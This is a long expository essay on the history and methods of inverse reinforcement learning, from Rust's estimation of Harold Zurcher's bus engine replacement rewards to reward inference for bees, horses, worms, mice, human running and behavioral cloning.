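Economists were trying to infer aims from choices by 1978, when Thomas Sargent published *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations*. Hiring and training cost money, so a firm adjusts its workforce gradually and must consider future wages as well as current ones. Sargent used records of regular employment, overtime employment and wages to estimate unknowns that included the costs of changing the workforce.

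A simplified version shows how to infer such a cost from the pace of hiring. Suppose a firm's penalty is the squared gap between its workforce and the ideal one, plus d times the squared change in its workforce. If the firm closes half of the remaining gap each quarter and barely discounts the future, d must be close to 2. A firm that ignored the future would behave the same way with d equal to 1.

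Sargent also had to specify how the firm forecasts wages. He assumed rational expectations, meaning that the firm's forecasts follow the process that generates wages. The observer can then estimate the firm's beliefs from wage records instead of asking for them. The assumption also links the hiring rule to the wage process in ways that can be tested against data. With a quadratic objective, the firm's best rule is linear, as in Kalman's problem, which makes the calculation manageable. But a quadratic objective suits a quantity that varies smoothly, like the size of a workforce, much better than a decision to do something or not.

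### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust, an economist then at the University of Wisconsin, set out to infer Harold Zurcher's objective from his decisions about when to replace bus engines. Zurcher was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Engineers had written a large literature on when to replace equipment, given the costs. Rust described his paper as addressing the "inverse" problem, writing, "I go backwards and infer the objective function."

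Zurcher supplied records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which gave 8,156 monthly observations but only 60 engine replacements.

Each month Zurcher either keeps an engine or replaces it. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in steps of 5,000 miles. His rewards are

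keep: −c(x) + ε₀

replace: −RC − c(0) + ε₁

RC is the cost of a replacement. The function c(x) covers running costs, including Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Rust preferred a straight line, c(x) = 0.001θx, and a square root curve. He set c(0) to zero because only the increase in cost with mileage affects the decision.

The ε terms represent things Zurcher knows and the observer does not, such as a driver's report that an old engine is running well, or that all the service bays are full. Without these terms, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. Zurcher had replaced engines at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, which rules out such a policy. If the ε terms follow an extreme value distribution, his decisions follow softmax choice with β set to 1.

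Rust estimated the unknowns by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the recorded data most probable. He first estimated how far buses travel in a month. Then, for each guess at RC and θ, a computer solved the smoothed Bellman equation for 90 mileage levels, calculated the probability of each of Zurcher's decisions and multiplied the probabilities. An outer loop adjusted the guess and repeated the process. With about 16,000 observations, one evaluation took an IBM PC around four minutes. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods have the same inner and outer loops.

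The estimates are in arbitrary units, but they can be converted into dollars because Zurcher had also told Rust what replacements cost. The last two rows of this table show the printed estimates for the straight-line cost in dollars.

| | Buses bought 1979–83 | Buses bought 1975 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual cost of a replacement | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Estimated RC, in model units | 11.73 | 10.08 |
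| Estimated θ | 4.83 | 2.29 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $1.71 |
| The same, if Zurcher ignored the future | $126 | $70 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the newer buses, slightly less than his printed estimates imply.)

Replacements for the newer buses cost about 25 percent more, yet Zurcher made them some 57,600 miles earlier on average. According to the model, he did so because he believed that running costs rose more than twice as fast on those buses.

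Rust also compared a forward-looking Zurcher, with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999, against one who cared only about the current month. With a straight-line cost, the forward-looking model fitted better. An improvement this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time for the newer buses and 5 percent for the older ones. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected discrepancies in the data processing and got essentially the same results.

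The conclusion depends on assuming that cost rises in a straight line with mileage. Under that assumption, the forward-looking model has a log-likelihood of −300.3 for all the buses together and the shortsighted one −306.6, where closer to zero is better. With a cubic cost curve, the figures are −296.5 and −296.4, and with no restriction on the curve's shape, they are identical. Rust acknowledged that the discount factor is unidentified unless one knows something about the form of the reward. He rejected the shortsighted model because the costs it implied were implausible. At $126 per 5,000 miles, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine. This is a good argument, but it relies on knowledge of buses that can't be inferred from Zurcher's choices alone.

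Rust could not choose among the cost functions with statistical tests either, so he asked Zurcher. He showed him several curves for the chance of replacing an engine at each mileage. Zurcher chose the ones from the straight-line and square root cost functions, which level off at 7 or 8 percent a month after 350,000 miles. His choice supports the model but isn't an independent test of it, because Rust used that choice in selecting the model.

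Rust could then use the inferred rewards to predict Zurcher's choices in situations the records did not cover. Engine prices had hardly changed, so a statistical summary of past replacements was no guide to what he would do if prices doubled. Rust changed the price in the model and solved the decision problem again. The forward-looking and shortsighted versions of the model agreed at the actual price but not at other prices, where the shortsighted version predicted a much stronger reaction.

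### Do people behave according to Bellman's principle?

Russell's reference list also includes a 1994 manuscript by Rust with this question as its title. Under Bellman's principle, an agent's remaining decisions must be the best ones for its current state, so past decisions should matter only through their effect on that state.

Rust found Zurcher's records "by and large consistent" with the model, but one of its assumptions failed for the newer buses. The model assumes that, given the mileage, the unobserved factors are independent from month to month, so last month's decision should not help to predict this month's, but for those buses it did. Rust suspected lasting differences between individual buses, which would be a fault in the model and not in Zurcher's reasoning. Rust had also deliberately chosen a favorable case, since Zurcher had more than twenty years of experience and good reason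 to do the job well.

Choices alone cannot show that behavior is not optimal, because some reward function will fit any policy. Optimality can be tested only when something else limits the reward. In professional tennis, for example, a server presumably wants to win the game. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Axel Anderson, Rust and two colleagues that took this reward as known and inferred what servers believe about the effect of serving in different directions. The study found that the servers did not play optimally and attributed this to distorted beliefs. If experts with a known aim and years of practice fall short, assuming optimal behavior is risky when the aim is unknown.

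### Two traditions with the same equations

Economists call Rust's approach structural estimation. Rawat and Rust find that it differs from inverse reinforcement learning mainly in how researchers solve the decision problem, how they draw inferences from the data, and why they want to know the reward. Economists want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, and whether it will leave them better off. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Kenneth Gillingham, Rust and three colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated the effects of other taxes. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on gasoline could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

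Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly want to train a machine to imitate an expert, and a wrong reward may be good enough for that. It is not good enough for economists, who want to predict how people will behave when their environment changes. Economists can sometimes test these predictions directly. Rawat and Rust cite work in which a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change.

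Economics and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at the same equations because they started from the same decision problem and both had to allow for choices that vary. Economists derived softmax choice by assuming that each option carries a random bonus that only the chooser sees. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived it in 2008 and 2010 by looking for the most random policy that still matched the expert's average feature values.

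The cyclist example shows why the two approaches lead to the same result. Suppose that on a soft tire Q is 10 for pumping and 9 for riding, with β at 1. The smoothed maximum is log(e¹⁰ + e⁹), or 10.31. She pumps on 73 percent of mornings, so the average Q of her choices is 9.73, which is 0.58 below the smoothed maximum. In the economic version, this difference is the average private bonus she gets by riding on the mornings when riding suits her. In the machine learning version, it is the entropy of her policy. The two quantities are equal for every softmax policy, so they enter Bellman's equation in the same way and no record of her choices can distinguish them.

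The two models also give the same estimates. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the likelihood is highest when the model's expected feature totals match the recorded ones, which is the condition Ziebart and colleagues imposed. Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic. Researchers in both fields have been slow to notice this, and according to the same survey, the economists' version was independently rederived as recently as 2024.

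The reason for the noise still matters when a machine takes over the job. If Zurcher's irregular decisions were mistakes, a machine that always takes the action with the highest estimated value will do better than he did. But a machine that has only the odometer reading may do worse if he was making good decisions from information it lacks, such as drivers' reports or whether the service bays were full.

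The fields also differ in how they choose among the many rewards that fit the observed behavior. Economists usually fix one reward in each state by assumption. In a 2026 study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, a reader who quits earns zero from then on, and the other rewards follow from this. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can match every recorded choice and still mispredict behavior in a new environment. Inverse reinforcement learning more often applies a general rule that uses no knowledge of the particular agent, such as choosing the reward that makes the observed behavior better than the alternatives by the widest margin.

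Economists and machine learning researchers now differ less in their computing methods than they used to. Economists have traditionally solved Bellman's equation for a list of states, while machine learning researchers approximate the solution from samples. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, propose a method for both fields that doesn't need an estimate of the transition probabilities. They test it on Zurcher's bus engine problem and on a version with a very large state space, where it matches or beats existing methods.

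### How much was new in 1998

The basic problem predates the 1998 proposal. Kalman had asked which objectives make a given rule optimal, and control theorists knew that there could be many. Rust inferred an objective from noisy records of choices made over time, called this the inverse problem, and saw that the answer depended on assumptions that could not be checked against the records. He credits four earlier studies, from 1984 to 1986, with the first estimates from decision models of this kind. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) treats Ng and Russell's paper as a continuation of Kalman's work, which is fair as far as the mathematics goes.

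Russell posed the problem in a more general form and to a different field. Kalman's formulation covered linear controllers, Sargent's a firm's demand for labor, and Rust's a choice from a short list of actions. Russell asked about any agent acting in an uncertain environment, and he included the agent's senses and body in the problem. He also connected the question to reinforcement learning, which could produce behavior from an inferred reward. Rust used his estimates to forecast the demand for engines and had no need for an agent that made Zurcher's decisions. AI researchers did want to build such agents, a goal that Ng and Russell stated explicitly in 2000.

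The economists could also get information from the people they studied. Zurcher kept a maintenance diary, knew what an engine cost, and could pick out which of a set of curves described him. Russell could not rely on such help, because the agents in the 1998 paper included animals.

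## Animals and people as agents whose reward is unknown

Russell's first reason for posing the problem came from the study of animals. By the 1990s researchers were using reinforcement learning to model how bees, birds and other animals learn, and they chose the reward functions themselves. Ng and Russell objected in 2000 that an animal's reward is unknown, and that researchers have to investigate it like any other fact about the animal. The 1998 paper already cites the models they were objecting to, along with two experiments on horses that support this argument better than the models do.

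### Rewards that modelers chose for bees and songbirds

In a 1995 paper in *Nature*, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and two colleagues modeled how a bee learns which flowers to visit. They based the model on a neuron in the honeybee brain that responds to sugar and connects to the regions that process odors. The simulated neuron computes the difference between the nectar the bee finds and the nectar it expected. This difference steers the bee toward or away from flowers of that color and corrects its expectation for the next visit, which is essentially temporal difference learning.

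One result the model had to reproduce came from the ecologist Leslie Real's experiment with bumblebees. Every blue artificial flower held 2 microliters of nectar. One in three yellow flowers held 6 microliters, and the other yellow flowers were empty. Both colors gave the same amount on average, but the bees made about 85 percent of their visits to blue flowers. The simulated bee also preferred the reliable color.

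The reward in this model depends on nectar alone. It rises quickly with the first drops and then levels off, so 6 microliters are worth less than three times as much as 2. If the reward were the square root of the volume, a blue flower would be worth 1.41 and a yellow one 0.82 on average, so a bee should prefer blue. But a bee that valued every drop equally could end up with the same preference if it relied mainly on its last few visits. After two empty yellow flowers, it would expect little from yellow, return to blue and get no chance to correct its estimate. The model's success therefore doesn't show that the modelers chose the right reward.

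Kenji Doya and Terrence Sejnowski published a model of song learning in the same year. A young zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult and then practices until its own song resembles it. In the model, a pathway in the forebrain makes small random changes to the syllables and reinforces those that bring them closer to the memorized song. The reward is the closeness of the match. The simulated bird learned to reproduce a real zebra finch's song with 90 percent accuracy, on a measure based on spectrograms. This is evidence that the pathway could work this way, but it is little evidence of what reward a real finch seeks, because any learner rewarded for imitation will imitate if it learns at all.

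Russell's list also includes work on conditioning, such as David Touretzky and Lisa Saksida's 1997 paper on "Skinnerbots", robots that learn the way laboratory rats and pigeons do. Conditioning is the easiest case to model because the experimenter keeps the rat hungry and controls the food, so there is little doubt about what the rat is working for. The reward is less certain for an animal running across a field, where nobody has set up these conditions.

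### Why horses change from a trot to a gallop

A horse on a treadmill trots at low speeds and gallops at high ones. In 1981, Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor offered an explanation for the change, based on how much oxygen ponies used at different speeds, including speeds at which the ponies had to keep up a gait they would normally have dropped. Energy use rose with speed along a different curve for each gait, and the ponies changed gait at about the speed where the curves crossed. At every speed, they seemed to choose the gait that used less energy. In reinforcement learning terms, their reward was the negative of the energy they used.

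Ten years later, Farley and Taylor (1991) reached a different conclusion in *A mechanical trigger for the trot-gallop transition in horses*. They reported that horses began to gallop at a speed where galloping took more energy than trotting. Switching to a gallop reduced the peak forces on the horses' muscles, tendons and bones, and presumably the chance of injury. Horses carrying weights switched at a lower speed but at the same level of force.

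A modeler who relied on the 1981 study would have included energy in the horse's reward, with a careful measurement to justify it. After 1991 the same modeler would have had to use something else, although horses trotted and galloped as before. The reward was a hypothesis, and it took a new experiment to put it in doubt. Watching more horses on a flat treadmill without a load would not have done so, because energy use and force both rise with speed.

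One can also combine the two explanations. Suppose a horse tries to keep E + wF low, where E is its energy use, F is the peak force on its legs, and w is the weight it gives to force. It should then gallop when

E(gallop) − E(trot) < w × [F(trot) − F(gallop)]

The left side is the extra energy a gallop uses, and the right side is the drop in force it brings, which w converts into units of energy. If w is zero, the horse changes gait where the energy curves cross, as in the 1981 study. In the 1991 study, a gallop used extra energy at the speed where the horses changed gait, so w must be positive. Dividing that extra energy by the drop in force at that speed gives w.

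Neither explanation has held up completely. In *The energetics of the trot–gallop transition*, Wickler, Hoyt and colleagues (2003) put seven horses on a treadmill, both level and at a 10 percent incline. They changed the speed in small steps, held each speed for a minute and recorded what the horses did. They then trained the horses to trot and gallop outside their usual ranges and measured their oxygen use. The table gives the average speeds in meters per second. The first row includes five horses for the level and four for the incline.

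| | Level | Incline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at which the energy curves cross | 5.11 | 4.43 |
| Fastest steady trot | 5.09 | 4.44 |
| Slowest steady gallop | 5.71 | 4.98 |

The horses trotted steadily up to almost exactly the speed at which galloping took less energy, which supports the 1981 explanation. At the slowest steady gallop, Farley and Taylor's definition of the transition, galloping took less energy than trotting, whereas Farley and Taylor had found the opposite. Wickler and colleagues could attribute the disagreement only to small differences in method and to the animals, since their horses averaged 467 kilograms and the 1991 ponies about 140.

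The incline tested the force explanation. Forces on the legs should be about the same uphill as on level ground, so a horse that responded only to force would change gait at the same speed on both. The horses changed gait at speeds about 13 percent lower on the incline. However, the evidence that the forces are similar is indirect. It comes partly from measurements of a tendon in turkeys, and a slope may shift some of the force from the forelegs to the hind legs.

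The horses kept switching gaits at speeds between their fastest steady trot and their slowest steady gallop. Energy use and force are both lower at a gallop in this range, so the inequality above holds for every positive w, yet the horses kept returning to a trot. Softmax choice would explain some of the switching, because the two gaits have nearly the same reward there. But it would spread the switching evenly on both sides of the crossing point, whereas the observed range starts at the crossing point and extends to higher speeds, both on the level and on the incline. Something other than energy and force seems to favor the trot. Wickler and colleagues also suspected another signal, and noted that stride frequency is the only quantity in their data that falls when a horse returns to a trot.

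Research on people is just as unsettled. Some of the studies that Wickler and colleagues review found that people start to run at the speed where running starts to use less energy than walking, and others found that they don't. One proposal is that the speed at which the ankle has to turn triggers the switch.

An observer also needs to know what the animal's body can do. Some horses carry a mutation in the DMRT3 gene that lets them amble at intermediate speeds and keep trotting or pacing when other horses would gallop. Someone who didn't know about the mutation might conclude that these horses dislike galloping. Dressage horses learn to hold a gait well outside its natural range of speeds, which their riders' wishes explain better than the horses' energy use.

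### What a bee has to weigh

Energy and force are two features of a possible reward for horses. Ng and Russell's own example has more. Their bee might weigh the nectar it collects against flight distance, time, and the risk from wind and predators. A multiattribute reward for such a bee could have the form

R = w₁ × nectar − w₂ × flight time − w₃ × wind − w₄ × danger

Ng and Russell found it hard to see how anyone could determine the relative weights in advance. Keeney and Raiffa's method requires an analyst to ask about hypothetical gambles, which is possible with a person but not with a bee.

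Biologists have since measured one of these trade-offs. The University of Oxford's *Bumblebees make decisions 'on the fly' to maximise energy returns* describes how Jonathan Pattrick and colleagues let bumblebees choose between two kinds of artificial flower. One kind held sugar-rich nectar but was too slippery to land on, so the bees had to spend energy hovering. The other held weaker nectar, but the bees could land on it. From more than 60,000 observations, the researchers concluded that the bees chose whichever flower gave the most energy for the time it took.

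Honeybees apparently have a different aim from bumblebees. According to Popular Science's *Bumblebees carbo-load on the fly*, honeybees choose flowers by how much energy they must spend to get the nectar, which probably lengthens a worker's life. A modeler who applied one kind of bee's reward to the other would get the weights wrong. The difference may arise because bumblebees store only a little nectar in the nest and so, according to the University of Cambridge's *Getting maximum calories in shortest time is the priority for bumblebees*, have to make the most of each chance to forage.

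Even for bumblebees, the result does not supply a fixed weight for time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slippery flower gives 12 units of energy and takes 12 seconds, while a flat one gives 8 units and takes 6 seconds. If the next flower is always 2 seconds away, a bee gains 12/14, or 0.86, units per second by visiting only slippery flowers and 8/8, or 1, by visiting only flat ones. If the flowers are 10 seconds apart, the rates are 12/22, or 0.55, for slippery flowers and 8/16, or 0.50, for flat ones. A bee that wants the most energy per second should therefore choose flat flowers in a dense meadow and slippery flowers in a sparse one.

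A reward equal to nectar minus a constant penalty per second cannot explain both of the bee's choices. The slippery flower gives 4 more units of nectar but takes 6 more seconds. The bee rejects it in the dense meadow, so the penalty must be above 0.67 units per second. The bee accepts it in the sparse meadow, so the penalty must be below 0.67. An observer who assumed this kind of reward would have to conclude that the bee's penalty for time had changed, when only the distance between flowers had changed.

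The contradiction disappears if the observer models the whole foraging trip, including the flowers the bee could have visited in the time it saved. Nectar alone then explains both choices, and the reward needs no separate weight for time. Which terms belong in the reward therefore depends on how much of the bee's situation the transition model covers, and also on how heavily the bee discounts the future. In the master's thesis *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng (2023) found that the field had not studied this well, and claims to have developed the first application to animals in which the discount factor is unknown as well as the reward.

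A modeler might even get the sign of the wind term wrong by penalizing headwinds because they slow the bee down. In *Going against the flow*, Combes, Gravish and Gagliardi gave bumblebees a choice in a flight tunnel, and the bees preferred to fly upwind. Their movements were more variable when they flew downwind, so perhaps a tailwind makes flight harder to control. In that case, wind would matter to the bee only through its effect on control or safety. Combes (2026), in *Biomechanical and behavioral trade-offs for bees foraging in complex environments*, proposes a "time-risk" framework for judging how insects adjust their flight in wind and clutter.

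The list of terms may be incomplete. Male bumblebees collect nectar for themselves, but they also leave scent marks on plants to attract mates, and no combination of nectar, time, wind and danger would explain the marking. Information can be another aim. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) compares simulated foragers that maximize reward with others that choose whatever tells them most about their surroundings. The reward maximizers collect more reward on average, while the information seekers collect it more reliably. The two kinds behave much alike as the environment becomes more or less predictable, so an observer with only a record of their choices could easily mistake one for the other.

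### Worms that had food at 20 degrees

Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to animals since the 2010s. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) list some of the early work in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. In separate studies, researchers mapped the rewards of rats in a square area before and after training, looked for leaders and followers in a flock of pigeons, and found that male and female shearwaters prefer different migration routes.

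One of the most thorough early studies concerns *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long. Worms that have lived at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while worms that went hungry there avoid it. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how the worms find their way without a map of the temperatures around them. They kept worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that had no food and was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. They used three such plates, centered on 17, 20 and 23°C.

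The state in this model is what the worm can sense, namely the temperature T and how fast it is changing, dT. A worm can't turn sharply at will, so the model starts from passive dynamics, p(s′|s), the probability of each next state if the worm just keeps going. The worm pays a cost for departing from this. Its best policy is then

π(s′|s) ∝ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

where v is the value of a state. The worm drifts as it would anyway, but with a pull toward states of high value. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the v that made the recorded movements most probable, with a penalty that kept neighboring states from having very different values. The reward follows from v:

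r(s) = v(s) − log Σₛ′ p(s′|s) exp(v(s′))

For well-fed worms, v was highest at 20°C with no change in temperature. At other temperatures, it was higher when the worm's temperature was moving toward 20°C, so the worms were using the rate of change to steer. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, v was lower at 20°C than at the temperatures around it, and they did not use the rate of change to escape that temperature.

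Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the model by dividing the recordings into nine parts and predicting each part from the other eight. A model with both variables predicted the worms' next state better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Evidence from a pair of neurons called AFD, which earlier work had shown respond to the rate of change, also supported the model. In worms without these neurons, the part of v that depends on the rate of change disappeared, and the worms headed for the cold instead of for 20°C. The model describes the worms' gradual turns well but does not account for their occasional sharp ones.

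These results are good evidence about what the worms respond to, but weaker evidence that they maximize a reward. The prediction test checks v, and the formula can derive a reward from any v. The model's one substantial claim is that a state attracts the worm equally strongly wherever the worm comes from, but none of the checks compared the model with one that drops this claim. A high reward at 20°C also doesn't mean that the worm values that temperature for its own sake, since it previously had food there. If it now found food at 25°C, the inferred reward would soon be out of date.

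### Thirsty mice in the dark

Fed and starved worms needed separate models because hunger changes what an animal wants. In mice, this happens within hours. Much of the recent work uses one dataset, in which ten thirsty mice explored a labyrinth for seven hours in the dark. The labyrinth has 127 nodes, and at each one a mouse can stay, go left, go right or turn back. One dead end has a water port that gives a drink at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that has just had a drink therefore gains nothing by waiting at the port, so the reward for being at that node cannot be fixed.

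Ashwood and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. The method describes the reward as a combination of several maps of the labyrinth, with weights that change gradually over time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu and colleagues (2023) instead assumed that the mice switch abruptly between a few separate rewards. They used about 200 trajectories from thirsty mice and about as many from mice with free access to water, and held back a fifth of each set for testing. Their model predicted the test data better than Ashwood and colleagues' model did.

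In both models, the chance of switching to another reward does not depend on what the mouse did earlier. Ke and colleagues made that chance depend on where the mouse is, and let the reward depend on the last few nodes it visited. The computation grows quickly, because a memory of just two nodes already gives the model 127², or 16,129, states. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced the fixed memory with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the path so far and uses it to estimate the mouse's current aim.

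Sheng and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and gave the model three rewards. One led the mice to the water, and another led them back to the entrance. The third, which Sheng and colleagues called exploration, had no clear destination. On held-out data the model had an average log-likelihood of −0.65, against −0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. If these are averages per step, the newer model typically gave a probability of 52 percent to the move the mouse made, and the older one 48 percent. A random choice among four moves would give 25 percent. However, the network receives each move as part of its input, so the comparison is fair only if the test scores use estimates of the mouse's aim from earlier moves.

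The names of the rewards are interpretations. Zhu and colleagues also found a reward that sent mice back to the entrance, which they called "tired". The number of rewards is partly a choice too. The fit kept improving as Sheng and colleagues added more, but they settled on three because further gains were small and earlier work had used three. A model that included thirst in the state could do without switching, because a single unchanging reward for drinking when thirsty would produce the same trips to the water.

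The scores are also weak evidence about rewards. In the method of Sheng and colleagues, the reward may depend on the move as well as on the node. By the same argument as in Cao and colleagues' softmax case, any set of move probabilities can be produced by some reward, so requiring each aim to have a reward does not restrict the probabilities. Behavioral cloning with three tables of move probabilities, and the same network to switch among them, would fit the recordings equally well. The improvement over earlier methods must come from a better account of when the mice switch.

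Ke and colleagues make a related point about the hidden Markov models that neuroscientists have long used to divide behavior into segments. Where each action leads to exactly one next state, the memoryless version of their method makes the same predictions as such a model, even though it derives the policy from a reward instead of cloning the behavior. Sheng and colleagues compare their method in the labyrinth only with other inverse reinforcement learning methods, so a model without rewards might have done as well.

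A reward that depended only on the node would be a stronger hypothesis, with 127 numbers for each aim instead of up to 508. An even better test would be to move the water port or open a new passage and see whether the inferred rewards predict the mice's new routes, which a table of their old moves could not do.

The models use the experimenters' map of the labyrinth, but the mice started without one. The observer may therefore not be able to tell whether a thirsty mouse that wanders is exploring for its own sake or doesn't know where the water is. The firefly task has the same problem, because the subject sees each target only briefly and has to act on a guess about its position. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* infers both beliefs and preferences, but tests its method only on simulated subjects. It warns that a good fit to real data would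 not prove that an animal reasons as the model assumes.

*Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior* (Jha, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to animals that are still learning. Its method allows rewards to either switch or change gradually with experience. Mice hunting crickets switched among a small set of objectives during a hunt. In mice learning a labyrinth with cues, the inferred rewards changed as learning progressed. In both cases the models predicted actions the researchers had held back, and simulated mice that followed the inferred rewards reproduced the main features of the real animals' performance.

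### A comparison with dopamine

Comparing the inferred reward with something other than behavior is one way around the weakness of prediction scores, as when Rust could compare his estimates with what Zurcher told him. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with mice that moved freely around an arena without food or any other explicit reward. The recordings include levels of dopamine, a chemical that carries signals related to reward, in a part of the brain called the dorsolateral striatum. The method infers a distribution of possible rewards for each situation instead of a single number.

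The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation. The agreement is modest, but the method inferred the rewards without access to the dopamine data, and a table of cloned moves contains no reward to compare with dopamine. It is also unclear how high the correlation should be. According to a well-known theory, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If so, a reward that the mouse fully expects would not change its dopamine level, and even a perfect estimate of the reward would only partly match the dopamine data.

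Rewards are also harder to infer in practice when an animal moves freely, because it can be anywhere and in any posture, whereas a labyrinth has a limited number of nodes. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) breaks the behavior of mice into recurring patterns, both in mazes and in natural movement. Inferring a reward from these patterns requires calculating the value of every state, which is feasible only when the states are discrete. For natural movement, the method therefore finds patterns but does not recover the rewards behind them.

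### A reward for human running

By one account, the idea began when Russell wondered what the human gait was optimal for. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Humanoid Locomotion*, Park and Levine tried to answer the same question about running. They recorded the joint angles of a person running, reproduced the run on a simulated body with 29 degrees of freedom, and inferred a reward from it. They say they were the first to do this with motion capture of real people.

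The reward is a weighted sum of features. It penalizes effort at each joint and deviations from a certain forward speed, pelvis height and upright posture. Other terms pull each foot toward a different target in each quarter of the stride, and the last keeps the arms close to their recorded movement. The method applies softmax choice to the run as a whole and finds the weights that make the recording most probable. To keep the calculation manageable, it considers only movements close to the recorded one.

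The simulated body ran well with this reward. It tumbled when Park and Levine rewarded only balance, forward speed and low effort, but this does not show that human runners care about more than those three things. Park and Levine point out that their optimization method tends to get stuck on poor solutions when the objective is so abstract, so the body may have tumbled because the search failed.

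The weights are hard to read as a description of what a runner wants. The largest, 2,180, is on the term that compares the arms with the recording at every moment, so the reward for the arms mostly reflects how closely they copy the recording. Weights on features with different units are not strictly comparable, however. Many of the foot targets are several meters above the ground, where no foot goes. The weight is 1.25 for the left knee and 0.46 for the right. The difference probably reflects one person's habits, or chance, since the weights come from a single run. Park and Levine wanted a reward detailed enough to produce a natural run and general enough to work in new conditions, and did not claim to have found the purpose of running.

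They tested the second property with a sideways push and with rough ground, comparing the inferred reward with a controller that only tried to stay close to the recorded run. After a push of 5,000 newtons for a tenth of a second, the simulated body with the inferred reward took a large step to the side and recovered. The comparison controller slid sideways implausibly and used very large forces to hold the recorded poses. Both did reasonably well on rough ground, so the simpler method was nearly enough there. Unlike the studies of mice, these tests changed the environment, but they only compared simulations. No one pushed the person who had made the original run, so it is unknown whether that person would have recovered with the same step.

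## Learning from experts by recovering their reward instead of copying their actions

Park and Levine inferred a reward so that a simulated body could run, which is closer to engineering than to the study of animals. Their work is an example of apprenticeship learning, the second use of inferred rewards that Ng and Russell named in 2000. By then, machines had been learning from demonstrators for more than ten years, mostly by copying their actions.

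### Steering, flying and swinging a pendulum

Most of the early systems used behavioral cloning, which learns a policy directly from recorded pairs of state and action. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a neural network that used camera images to steer a vehicle along a road. Later versions learned by watching a person drive. In 1992 Claude Sammut and three colleagues recorded people flying a simulated airplane and extracted rules from the logs for setting the controls based on readings such as altitude and airspeed. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list both systems as notable successes. Neither system needed a reward, because both copied how a demonstrator responds to each situation.

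In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) taught a robot arm to swing a pendulum upright and found that copying the demonstrated motion was not enough. Their robot learned a reward function from the demonstration and a model of the task from its own attempts. A planner then used both to compute a policy. Because the model had errors, adding a component that learned the task without the model also helped.

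This work came a year before Russell's paper and already combined a demonstration with a reward and a transition model. But as Abbeel and Ng describe it, the reward penalized the squared deviation from the demonstrated path, so the robot copied the path. That suits a pendulum, which hangs in the same place every time, but highway traffic is always different, and a car that reproduced the demonstrator's path would eventually crash.

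A demonstration can even help a machine with a different aim. Price and Boutilier, in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the observer its own reward and used a mentor only as a source of information about the environment. The observer sees the mentor move from one state to another but does not see the action. If the observer has at least the mentor's abilities, one of its own actions must have the same effect, so it can add this unknown action to Bellman's equation as an extra option:

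V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), Σₛ′ P_m(s′|s) V(s′) }

R is the observer's own reward, and P_m contains the frequencies of the mentor's moves. A cyclist who sees a stranger ride out of an alley learns that the alley is passable, regardless of where the stranger was going.

### How one small error leads to another

In behavioral cloning, small errors can compound once the machine acts by itself. Suppose a careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so almost all the recorded images show the road from there. If the clone steers a little too far to the right, its camera shows the road from nearer the shoulder, and the recordings contain little or nothing about what to do there. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong, and a wrong action takes it farther from the recorded positions. The problem is worse when the driver is better, because the recordings then include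 fewer recoveries from mistakes.

The damage grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a clone makes ten decisions a second, errs once in 10,000 decisions in familiar states, and never recovers from an error. On average, it will spend 1.8 seconds of a one-minute drive off course, and 6.9 seconds of a two-minute drive. Doubling the drive nearly quadruples the damage because the clone has twice as many chances to err and stays off course about twice as long after an error. If it could recover at once, the damage would only double. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) credits the general result to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that a clone's expected damage grows with the square of the number of steps.

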